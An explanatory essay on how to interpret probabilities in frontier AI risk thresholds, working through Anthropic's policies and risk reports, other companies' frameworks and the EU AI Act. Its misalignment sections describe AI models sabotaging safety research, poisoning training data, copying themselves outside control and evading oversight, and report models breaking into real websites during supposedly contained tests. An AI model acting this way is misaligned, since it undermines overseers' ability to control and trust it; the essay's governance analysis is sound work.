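# What kind of probability do frontier AI risk thresholds refer to?

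## What is a risk threshold, and what can its probability mean?

A risk threshold is a stated limit on how probable a harm of a given severity may be before development or deployment of a technology must stop or change. Nuclear and aviation regulators have long used such limits, and the idea has more recently entered the governance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. AI companies now publish safety frameworks that set out when they will add safeguards to a model or hold it back, and governments have begun to legislate on the same risks. Many of these texts treat some harms as too likely to accept, but "likely" could describe how strongly an assessor believes the harm will come, the number a group of experts arrives at, or how prone the world actually is to produce the harm. The same model can therefore meet a threshold under one of these meanings and fail it under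 another.

Risk itself combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and the EU AI Act defines it in nearly those words. There is more than one way to do the combining. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continually, uses expected harm: multiply the size of each possible harm by its probability and add up the results. A risk threshold instead picks out one level of severity and caps the probability of reaching it:

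$$P(\text{harm of at least } S \text{ during period } T) \le p$$

The two measures can rank systems differently. Suppose that use of one model causes ten deaths every year in scattered accidents and could never cause a large disaster. Use of a second model has a 0.5% probability each year of killing 1,000 people and is otherwise harmless, so its expected toll is five deaths a year. The second model has the lower expected harm, but it is the only one of the two that could exceed a limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

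Most thresholds that AI developers use are not risk thresholds. A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model. It is easy to check but a poor guide to danger, because developers may be able to build high-risk systems with less computation than people once believed, as the industry body Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards, such as the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen. It is used in place of a direct estimate of risk. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) counts the matching safeguards as part of the threshold, but warns that other people mean the ability alone.

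### The 2024 proposal

The current debate starts from Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They argued, plausibly, that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds. If a company declares an ability too dangerous, people can ask why it didn't draw the line a little higher. A good answer will be that a model with that ability makes some harm too probable, so the company might as well state the highest probability it will accept. To express risk thresholds in a general form, Koessler and colleagues borrowed the F/N diagram from safety engineering. For each value of N, the diagram sets a maximum yearly frequency for accidents that kill N or more people.

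Koessler and colleagues thought the drawback of risk thresholds was that risk is much harder to evaluate reliably than capability. They therefore recommended that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then make decisions mainly by the capability thresholds. If risk estimates improved, risk thresholds could play a more direct role in decisions. They also thought that regulators, not companies, should ultimately set risk thresholds.

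For example, suppose the limit is a 0.1% probability per year of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Analysts judge that in any year there is a 2% probability that a capable group attempts such an attack with a model's help, and they ignore the possibility of two attempts in one year. The risk then stays within the limit as long as an attempt has at most a 5% probability of success, because 2% × 5% = 0.1%. The analysts look for the level of biological skill at which a model's help would raise the probability of success above 5%, and make that level the capability threshold. The company can then test models for that level of skill without estimating the risk again.

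A capability threshold keeps risk at the intended level only if conditions outside the model stay the same. If attempts become twice as probable, the risk from a model just under the threshold doubles to 0.2%, and no test of the model will reveal the change. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) criticizes current capability thresholds for often leaving out outside factors such as the threat landscape. The threshold also still depends on the probabilities of 2% and 5% that the analysts used to set it, and one can still ask what kind of probability those were.

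Capability thresholds were the most common type in early 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and Ziosi and colleagues found that they still were a year later. The 166 experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed in autumn 2024 broadly agreed on the obstacles to more direct thresholds: reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, and companies may underestimate their own risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit.

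### What the number is a probability of

From here on, the worked examples use one invented threshold, which allows at most a 0.1% probability per year that use of a model causes 1,000 or more deaths.

We need to know what the 0.1% is a probability of before we can ask what kind of probability it is, and the wording leaves several things open. "Use of a model" could mean a single interaction or everything that people do with the model in a year. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) finds this ambiguity in legal discussions of the probability of harm. If each interaction has a one-in-a-trillion probability of leading to the disaster, independently of the others, and users have ten billion interactions in a year, the yearly probability is about 1%, ten times the limit. It also matters whether the 1,000 deaths must come from one incident or may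 add up over the year, and whether the estimate describes the model without safeguards or the residual risk, meaning the risk left after safeguards are in place.

The period matters in a similar way. A model with a 0.1% probability of causing the disaster each year has about a 1% probability of causing it within ten years. Aviation rules set probabilities per flight-hour, a natural unit for aircraft. AI models have no equally natural unit, so whoever writes the threshold has to choose one.

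Whether a model exceeds a threshold can also depend on whether the threshold refers to absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk includes every disaster in which the model played a causal part. Marginal risk is the risk that the model adds to a chosen baseline, which might be a world without AI or one that already contains other developers' systems. Suppose there is a 0.15% probability per year that attackers use a certain model to kill 1,000 people, but in two-thirds of those cases they would have done so with a competitor's model if this one hadn't existed. The absolute risk is 0.15%, which is over the limit, but the marginal risk against a baseline that includes the competitor's model is 0.05%, which is under it.

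Koessler and colleagues usually prefer the marginal version when AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. They say the increase should be measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no AI-free baseline to subtract.

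Even when a baseline exists, it can be generous. If every developer may use its competitors' models as the baseline, each can add a small permitted amount of risk while the total keeps growing, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the growth could be exponential. Koessler and colleagues raise a related concern that if the baseline includes models competitors have yet to release, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. These are strong reasons to be suspicious of a marginal threshold that does not name its baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers currently use several baselines, including human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models.

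### Three readings of 0.1%

Even if a threshold specifies the absolute risk from all uses of one model over one year, with its safeguards on, the 0.1% can mean different things. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), Alan Hájek sets out the three main concepts of probability that philosophers usually distinguish: an agent's degree of confidence, the support that evidence lends to a claim, and a physical feature of the world that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Risk assessors add a practical device, the pooled judgment of a panel.

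A credence is a particular assessor's degree of belief that something will happen, from 0 to 1. On this reading, the example threshold limits how confident the assessor may be that the disaster will occur. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes such probabilities as statements about an assessor's beliefs, given what that assessor knows. Two honest people can therefore have different credences about the same model.

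A consensus estimate is a single probability that combines the judgments of several experts using a stated procedure. The procedure may be as simple as an average, or it may involve discussion. For example, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adapts the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, look at the group's answers and revise their own.

A physical chance is a feature of the world that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. It is shown in long-run frequencies or in a system's tendency to fail. For example, a loaded die has the same chance of landing on six even if everyone thinks it is fair. If a risk threshold refers to physical chance, it limits how prone the model and its surroundings actually are to disaster.

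The readings give different answers in the following case. A developer is about to release a model with strong biology skills, behind a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The physical chance that use of the model kills 1,000 or more people in the coming year is 0.01% if the filter is sound and 0.6% if it has a certain hidden flaw. Everyone accepts these two figures, but nobody knows whether the filter has the flaw.

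The developer's chief assessor thinks the flaw 10% likely. Her credence in the disaster is the weighted average, 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 0.6% = 0.069%, so the model meets the threshold. Five outside experts put the probability of the flaw at 5%, 10%, 10%, 30% and 50%. The same arithmetic gives them credences in the disaster from about 0.04% to about 0.31%, with a mean of 0.13%. If the agreed procedure is to take the mean, the model breaches the threshold. The physical chance of the disaster is either 0.01% or 0.6%, depending on whether the flaw exists.

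| Reading of the example threshold | Probability per year | Limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Chief assessor's credence | 0.069% | met |
| Consensus estimate (mean of five experts) | 0.13% | breached |
| Physical chance, if the filter is sound | 0.01% | met |
| Physical chance, if the filter is flawed | 0.6% | breached |

The assessor and the panel disagree about how likely the flaw is, as competent people often do, and nobody has lied or miscalculated. The 0.13% is odd because it matches none of the five experts' own estimates. On the physical reading, the model has a definite status on release day, which nobody can discover by examining anyone's opinions more closely.

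A weakness of the credence reading is that an assessor can be sincere but careless. Evidential probability is a stricter standard. It is the degree of belief that the available evidence supports, whatever any assessor actually believes. Suppose outside testers had examined ten earlier filters of the same design and found the flaw in three. The reports are in the company's files, but the chief assessor has not read them. If nothing else bears on the question, the evidence supports a probability of roughly 30% for the flaw, and so about 0.19% for the disaster. This evidential probability breaches the threshold even though her credence meets it. An overseer could fairly tell her that she got the answer wrong, which would be strange if the threshold referred only to her own belief.

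Evidence is seldom as neat as three filters in ten. In *On Individual Risk* (2018), the statistician Philip Dawid sees no routine, unambiguous way to compute what he calls logical probability. The paper surveys what people could mean by the risk of a single event, such as one prisoner reoffending or one patient falling ill. Dawid sorts these meanings by whether they treat probability as belonging to groups or to individuals. Frequencies belong to groups, while personal probabilities (his term for credences) and propensities, or chances, belong to individual events. He explains personal probabilities as the odds at which a person would bet. For propensities, he finds little guidance on how to assess one except by going back to frequencies.

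Going back to frequencies raises the problem of choosing a comparison group. We can estimate the risk that a man named Sam will die within twelve months by counting deaths among people like him, but the answer changes with the traits we match. If we match every trait, the group contains only Sam. Much the same problem arises with a new AI model.

Dawid also collects examples of people confusing these meanings. In a street survey on what a 30% chance of rain means, several people in New York and Berlin answered that three in ten meteorologists expect rain. When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a probability of 95%, a radio commentary suggested that 95% of scientists agreed. Both mistook a probability for the share of experts who hold a view. A consensus estimate could be misread in the same way, since every expert on a panel might agree that the probability of a disaster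 is only 0.05%.

Dawid finds every account unsatisfactory to some degree. He denies that objective individual risks exist. This is contested, since the philosopher Karl Popper and others have defended propensities as real. Dawid's own tentative practice is to state the odds at which he would bet, given everything he knows about the case, and to let others judge him by how his past forecasts turned out. He doesn't want people to stop talking about individual risk, but he thinks anyone who uses the term should explain what they mean by it.

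## What do AI companies mean when they call a risk low or unacceptable?

AI companies seldom put a number on the risk they will accept. They call a risk "low" or "acceptable", or promise not to make a disaster "significantly more likely", and they rarely explain what kind of likelihood they mean. Their wording gives some clues, but the reasons they give when they change a rating are more revealing.

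AI companies' frameworks compare badly with risk management in older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In December 2025, twelve companies' frameworks scored between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%, on 65 weighted criteria adapted from those industries' practice. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyze, evaluate and reduce risks, and how they govern the process. Some of the gap is probably because the older industries have had decades to develop their methods. Anthropic is the best case to study because it also publishes regular reports in which it applies its own risk terms to its own models.

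### "Reliably low" and "significantly more likely"

Anthropic first published its framework for catastrophic risks in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the company originally set out the safeguards it would need to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level and promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time.

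That promise is now conditional. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) recommends what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", but it does not commit Anthropic to following the recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the world could become less safe. It does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

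"Reliably low" is the closest the policy comes to a risk threshold, but Anthropic gives no maximum probability. It explains "catastrophic" with examples, such as existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems. The relevant period is one of "rapid advances in AI capabilities", however long it lasts.

Anthropic's phrase "reliably low" could mean that the risk itself stays low while models improve and attackers adapt, which suits physical chance. It could also mean that people have good grounds for relying on the risk being low, which suits evidential probability. The mention of rapid advances makes the first reading a little more natural. Neither reading fits a single assessor's credence well, because an assessor who paid no attention could have a low credence throughout.

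Anthropic's more specific recommendations point more clearly toward physical chance. One applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. The developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing the model. People become more likely to cause harm when something in the world changes, such as the quality of the advice they can get. If an assessor learns that a terrorist group has twice as many members as she thought, her credence in an attack goes up, but the model has not made the group any more likely to succeed.

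The argument for physical chance is even stronger for sabotage by AI systems. A developer should show that its systems will not bring about "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Suppose an AI system falsified the results of safety research and nobody noticed. No assessor's credence would change, so on the credence reading the sabotage would leave the odds unchanged. That can't be what Anthropic means.

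Companies rarely put a number on words like "substantially", but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives an example. It prioritizes forms of sabotage that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, such as a proportional increase of 50% or more. As Koessler and colleagues illustrated with heart attacks and shark attacks, the same proportional increase can add very different amounts of risk, depending on the starting probability. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 2%, a 50% increase adds one percentage point. If it starts at 0.002%, a 50% increase adds only 0.001 percentage points. Against a limit of 0.1%, the first addition is ten times the limit and the second is a hundredth of it.

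The demand for a "strong argument" involves evidential probability. A developer does not meet it if its chief assessor merely feels confident, or if its model is in fact harmless but the developer cannot show this. The demand also resembles a requirement for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic says safety-case methods inspired parts of its 2024 version.

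Anthropic's standard for evidence rises with the danger. While sabotage is "merely plausible", the argument about its risk can be fairly simple and rest on what models can't do. Once AI systems carry out much of the analysis behind risk assessments, Anthropic wants "very high evidentiary standards", because those systems might have tampered with the evidence. It doesn't say how probable a conclusion must be before the argument for it counts as strong. It admits that developers may differ greatly over what makes a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to judge.

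So the recommendation on weapons seems to combine two readings by requiring the evidence to strongly support the claim that a physical chance has not gone up much. The recommendation doesn't put a number on "strongly" or "much", and a developer could be strict about one and lax about the other.

The word "acceptable" is harder to match to any kind of probability. Anthropic commits to explaining in its Risk Reports whether the risks it has identified "are justified by corresponding benefits", and in February it concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Such a test has no fixed limit, so a 0.5% probability of disaster might be acceptable for a model that cures diseases but not for one that writes advertisements. When the absolute risk from the whole industry is high, Anthropic may also justify going ahead on the basis of its marginal risk, the risk that it adds, but it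 must then publish an analysis of its competitors and of the benefits of continuing.

Other companies' 2025 frameworks were similarly mixed. OpenAI required safeguards that would "sufficiently" minimize the risk of severe harm, which it defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This specifies the severity but leaves the probability to the judgment of whoever reviews the safeguards, so the probability is most naturally read as a degree of belief. Google DeepMind defined its capability thresholds as levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. "Heightened" suggests a change in physical chance, while "may" expresses doubt about whether that change has occurred. Meta asked whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario, which is a question about cause and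 effect that includes no explicit probability.

xAI came closest to a number. One of its criteria for releasing a model in 2025 was that the model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. This is a frequency, and outsiders can measure it by repeating the test, so the physical reading fits well. But it is a frequency of answers and not of disasters. If a model answers one such query in twenty and each attempt is independent, a person who tries twenty times has a 64% probability of getting at least one answer.

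### The probability inside a capability threshold

Anthropic has a capability threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute" for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs that, without the model, would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. It suggests comparing this with a world where people have only the best AI models of 2023.

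The choice of this level of ability depends on a probability, as in Koessler and colleagues' scheme, although this definition doesn't include one. The scarcity of specialists presumably keeps down the yearly probability of an attack, and a model that removed that scarcity would raise the probability too much.

Another probability is involved when the company decides whether a particular model has the ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, shows what the evidence can look like. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, it met every criterion for one of ten pathogens. Two chemistry experts found its help comparable to that of a knowledgeable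 specialist, and a third gave it zero out of four.

None of these scores is a probability of harm, and deriving one from them would take many more steps. Anthropic doubts that the DNA test is a good guide to whether the designs would work biologically. The company found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the lower threshold, which covers known weapons, and chose to treat the model as if it did. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model does not cross the higher threshold, which covers new weapons, but restricted access to some of the model's biological abilities anyway.

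The uncertainty here must come from the assessors' limited knowledge rather than physical chance. Anthropic had finished training the model before it made these judgments, so the model either had the ability or lacked it. This affects compliance with a limit such as the example threshold of 0.1% per year. Suppose the yearly probability that use of a model kills 1,000 or more people is 0.4% if the model can replace a specialist and 0.02% if it can't. If assessors think there is a 15% probability that the model has this ability, they should give the disaster a probability of 0.15 × 0.4% + 0.85 × 0.02% = 0.077%, which is within the limit. At 30%, the result is 0.134%, which exceeds it. In both cases the assessors could correctly say that the model has probably not crossed the capability threshold, but readers also need the assessors' probability for the ability to tell whether the risk is within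 the limit.

Anthropic avoided some of this trouble with the lower threshold by treating a model as if it had crossed it. This approach lets a company apply safeguards without first establishing whether the model has the ability. The company still has to decide how likely the ability must be before it applies them. In the example, the break-even probability is about 21%, far below 50%.

Outsiders can't see the probability, so they also can't tell if a company changes it. Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026. The old version covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant groups, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a news report on the company's second Risk Report. In that August Risk Report, Anthropic said its models may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

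Anthropic says the new wording tracks the threat better. The company may have decided that significant help carries less risk than it had thought, in which case the probability it will tolerate has stayed the same, or it may now tolerate a higher one. Neither version of the threshold came with a probability, so an outsider can't tell which happened. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) raises a separate worry, that the new definition leaves out every route to a weapon except replacing scarce experts.

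### How "very low" became "low"

The August 2026 Risk Report shows most clearly what Anthropic means by its ratings, because Anthropic changed one of them and explained why. That rating concerns misalignment, which means roughly that a model's internal processing conflicts with what its developers intend or with what a reasonable person would accept. A misaligned model with wide access to an organization's systems could do something that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

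Anthropic's rating barely changed for almost a year. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and the company's first full Risk Report used nearly the same words in February 2026. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (Anthropic, 2026) for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". "Very low" therefore covers risks that Anthropic itself considers different in size. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5, whose summary had called the risk "low" while the body called it "very low".

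In August Anthropic deliberately moved the rating to "low", citing its "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Models had broken into real websites during tests that were supposed to be contained, and thezvi points out that Anthropic didn't notice until it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI. Yet The Next Web reports that the company also said its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". In a review published in the report, Anthropic's own model Claude described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

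#### What the rating measures

In August, Anthropic defined the risk as the "expected total unmitigated catastrophic harm" from misaligned processing in the models it was assessing, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a commentary on the report. The company divided this total by whether somebody engineered the misalignment or it arose naturally in training, and by whether the catastrophe came about through one of eight pathways or some other way. The eight pathways include a model undermining safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and copying itself onto computers outside the company's control.

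For natural misalignment acting through the eight pathways, Anthropic distinguished three kinds. There is misalignment that it already has reason to think exists. There is unknown misalignment that is pervasive, meaning that it would show itself across a broad range of situations. And there is unknown misalignment that depends on context and so might never appear in testing. For each kind, as thezvi sets out, the company multiplied three factors:

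$$R=\sum_k P_k \times H_k \times U_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that misalignment of kind $k$ occurs, $H_k$ is the catastrophic harm expected if it does, and $U_k$ is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic's reasons for expecting a low total differ by kind. Known misalignment has already occurred, so its probability is high, and Anthropic relies on the harm being small and on preventing most of it. For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic relies on the probability being very low, because it is only somewhat confident that it could limit the harm. It also considers the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment low, but is less confident about this.

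Several of these judgments depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. If they had such abilities, a lack of alarming observations would be much weaker evidence that nothing was wrong. The factors are therefore less independent than they appear in the formula.

This total, like any expected harm, doesn't determine whether a model meets a limit on the probability of a disaster. Suppose there is a 0.5% probability per year that a model is dangerously misaligned, that the harm without safeguards would be 100,000 deaths, and that safeguards leave 10% of the harm. The expected harm is 0.5% × 100,000 × 10% = 50 deaths per year. If the safeguards prevent nine in ten disasters and have no effect on the tenth, the probability of a disaster is 0.05% per year, within the example limit of 0.1%. If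 they instead reduce every disaster to 10,000 deaths, the probability is still 0.5%, five times the limit. Anthropic's word "low" would cover both cases.

The factors also seem to call for different kinds of probability. A finished model either is or isn't pervasively misaligned, even if nobody can detect it, so a 2% probability that it is misaligned describes the evidence or somebody's degree of belief. Anthropic's division into known and unknown misalignment confirms this, because a discovery can move misalignment from one group to the other without any change in the model. The fraction of harm that gets past safeguards is more like a physical chance, because testers can stage harmful actions repeatedly and count how often the monitoring catches them, although a real misaligned model might behave differently from the staged cases.

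#### Which reading fits the change?

The credence reading easily explains the August change. An assessor might think that the yearly chance of the disaster in the example threshold is 0.02% if monitoring works well and 0.8% if it has a serious blind spot. If she gives the blind spot a probability of 5%, her credence in the disaster is 0.95 × 0.02% + 0.05 × 0.8% = 0.059%. If she then learns that the company overlooked several incidents and raises the probability of a blind spot to 15%, her credence rises to 0.137%. A model that met the limit last week now breaches it, even though neither the model nor the two possible chances have changed.

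Greater uncertainty can lower a credence as well as raise it. If she had started 90% sure of the blind spot and then dropped to 50%, she would have become more uncertain about it but less worried about the disaster. In Anthropic's case, greater uncertainty raises the credence because the rating started very low, so the risk could turn out to be much greater but not much smaller.

Anthropic's ratings are hard to interpret as best estimates of a physical chance, because in August the company chose a higher rating than the one it considered best supported. It thought that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Learning about old incidents can change an estimate of a chance without changing the chance itself, so the company could have reported a higher best estimate if it had thought the incidents justified one.

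The physical reading is still possible if the rating is a cautious upper limit. An engineer who isn't sure how strong a bridge is may assume a strength well below her best guess, and the less sure she is, the lower the strength she assumes. On this view, Anthropic kept the same estimate but allowed a wider margin of error. The August change therefore doesn't prove that the company's ratings are credences, but it does show that they depend on the company's uncertainty as well as on the danger. Anyone who compares two ratings needs to know which of these has increased.

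Of the possible interpretations, a consensus estimate in the strict sense fits the company's rating least well. Senior staff disagreed and the company settled on one word, but it has published no rule for combining their judgments into a rating. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give the final approval.

The evidential reading depends on what counts as evidence. The arguments in the report may well have supported "very low" by themselves. But the discovery that Anthropic had overlooked incidents is also evidence, and it affects how much to trust those arguments. All the evidence together could support "low". This seems to me the most charitable interpretation of the decision, and it would also explain why informed people inside the company could disagree about it.

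According to both commentaries, Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". That risk is part of the overall risk, which can't be smaller than any of its parts. So, as thezvi notices, if "low" and "very low" are bands on a single scale, the overall risk had to be at least "low" regardless of any new uncertainty. Either the incidents weren't needed to justify the new rating, or Anthropic doesn't use the words as strictly as its formula suggests.

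Earlier ratings also suggest that the company has no settled way of handling uncertainty. In February, Anthropic described the risk from new chemical and biological weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", stating the uncertainty separately from the rating. In August, it raised its misalignment rating because of uncertainty. Using the February approach, it might have rated misalignment risk "very low, but with increased uncertainty", while the August approach might have put the risk from new weapons above "low".

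#### A rating corrected in hindsight

Another change in the August report points toward the physical reading. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms that contractors use to rate and test the models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and held around 133 million exchanges. Many of the vendors that supplied the contractors could not have screened out even a poorly qualified attacker. Anthropic hadn't considered these platforms when it rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" in February. It has since revised its estimate of the February risk to "low".

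This revision makes little sense if the rating was a credence, because a later discovery can't change what the assessors believed in February. The risk could have been higher than they believed only if it was something separate from their belief. Physical chance fits well, because unfiltered models were available to thousands of loosely vetted people. Evidential probability also fits, if the evidence includes facts that the company could have found in its own systems. Anthropic was treating the old rating as a mistake about the world or about the evidence, not as an honest report of what the assessors believed.

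The company didn't find that anyone had exploited the gap. An automated search flagged 1,197 transcripts, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk in the real world, which seems inconsistent with a higher rating for the same months. Both judgments could be right if the gap probably made no difference but had a small probability of making a large one. The revised rating would then still be a degree of belief, but formed with better information.

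Anthropic's comment on the discovery is less ambiguous. It now sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Those issues either existed already or they didn't, so only their probability given the evidence can have increased. In the policy's recommendations, by contrast, people "become" more likely to cause harm because a model helps them. The company talks about likelihood to describe both how the world is and how much it knows, and rarely says which it means.

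Outsiders can object to a rating on one of these grounds but not the other. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, an independent evaluator's assessment of the February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. That criticism of the evidence could be correct even if the physical chance of a catastrophe was tiny.

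### A threshold that a forecast can cross

Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers explicitly to what the company believes. The company is concerned that AI systems could speed up AI research so much that other dangers arrive very quickly. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also declare the threshold met because of a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. It counts an acceleration as dramatic if "we observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

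The doubling is defined fairly exactly as making in one year the progress that would otherwise take two. If developers normally triple the computation they use each year and also make their methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold a year, or 81-fold over two years. At the doubled rate, they would make that 81-fold gain in one year. Anthropic compares the new rate with the one it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed significantly.

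In July 2026 the company added that a steady overall rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that a steady rate is a reason to expect that rate to continue, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of a self-reinforcing process. So even the observed part of the test involves forecasting the trend.

In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold, partly because "we do not observe a sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration". On November 9, it judged in a system card that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold either, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale, the company announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress,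 not on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that an earlier amendment had said only that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Zinner is right that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. They also rest on different kinds of fact. Anyone with the right data could check whether progress has doubled, but whether Anthropic expects it to double depends on the company's own forecast, so Anthropic can meet that threshold just by changing its forecast.

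A threshold based on a company's expectations makes sense because, if AI research starts to accelerate sharply, a company that waits to measure the acceleration over several generations of models may act too late. But outsiders can't observe an expectation, and a company that wanted to avoid the consequences of crossing the threshold could be slow to form one. Anthropic, however, declared the threshold met in November, before it had observed the doubling.

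This is still a capability threshold, so crossing it doesn't mean that the probability of a catastrophe has passed some limit. "Expect" refers to a belief but doesn't specify how strong it must be. Suppose forecasters see a 40% probability that the rate of progress will quadruple and a 60% probability that it will stay the same. Their average forecast is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 times the current rate, which is more than double, but they also think it more likely than not that the rate won't double. They have therefore met the threshold if "expect" refers to the average, but not if it means "think more likely than not".

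## What kind of likelihood do laws and regulatory proposals refer to?

Many AI companies wrote their safety frameworks to keep a promise to governments. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. A footnote let them define the thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, so a company could keep the promise without mentioning probability. The word "deemed" suggests a judgment, which was mainly the company's to make, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government.

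The laws that the EU, California and New York have passed use many words for likelihood but set no maximum probability of catastrophe. Most of those words fit evidential probability, the degree of belief that the available evidence supports, better than private credence. Several also refer to something like a physical chance.

### Probability in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines risk by combining the severity of harm with "the probability of an occurrence of harm". The European Commission's *Article 3* still uses this wording, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change it when it amended the Act in July. Legislators wrote "the probability", as if each harm had only one, and did not specify whose it was. This wording fits credence poorly, because two honest providers can have different credences about the same system.

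The definition comes from product safety, where the physical reading is natural. *Risk*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, shows that the EU's general product safety law has almost the same wording. A regulator who wants to know how likely a type of toaster is to start a fire can count the fires among the millions sold. Nobody can count AI catastrophes this way, and EU officials have not offered another method. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific way of calculating risk in anything from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines.

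The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, are more about evidence. Providers must identify "known" and "reasonably foreseeable" risks and reduce the residual risk until it "is judged to be acceptable". A risk can only be known or foreseeable to someone who has information about it. The Act doesn't say who judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, but initially the provider does.

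#### "Unacceptable risk" is a list

Summaries of the Act usually put "unacceptable risk" at the top of a scale. This level consists of the practices that Article 5 bans. Nobody places a system there by comparing a probability with a limit, although its position on a scale makes it sound like a risk threshold. For example, police may not use real-time facial recognition in public places, apart from some exceptions. Gasiola and colleagues point out that this ban depends only on how severely the practice interferes with people's rights. The ban would still apply if a police force showed that its system had a 0.001% probability of harming anyone.

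A list is practical because a company can tell whether it is doing a named thing much more easily than whether a probability exceeds a limit. The exceptions show that legislators had already weighed the harm of each practice against its purposes. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons, even though the intrusion on the worker may be the same. "Unacceptable" here is closer to Anthropic's cost-benefit test than to a limit such as 0.1% per year.

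Two of the bans do include a likelihood. They cover systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, if the system causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely to cause" it. "Reasonably likely" could mean that a sensible person with the available evidence would expect the harm, which would make the probability evidential. But "reasonably" could also just mean "fairly", as in "reasonably warm", and would then specify only how high the probability must be, not what kind it is. The German version of the Act, which has equal legal force, uses *mit hinreichender Wahrscheinlichkeit* ("with sufficient probability"), which favors the second meaning.

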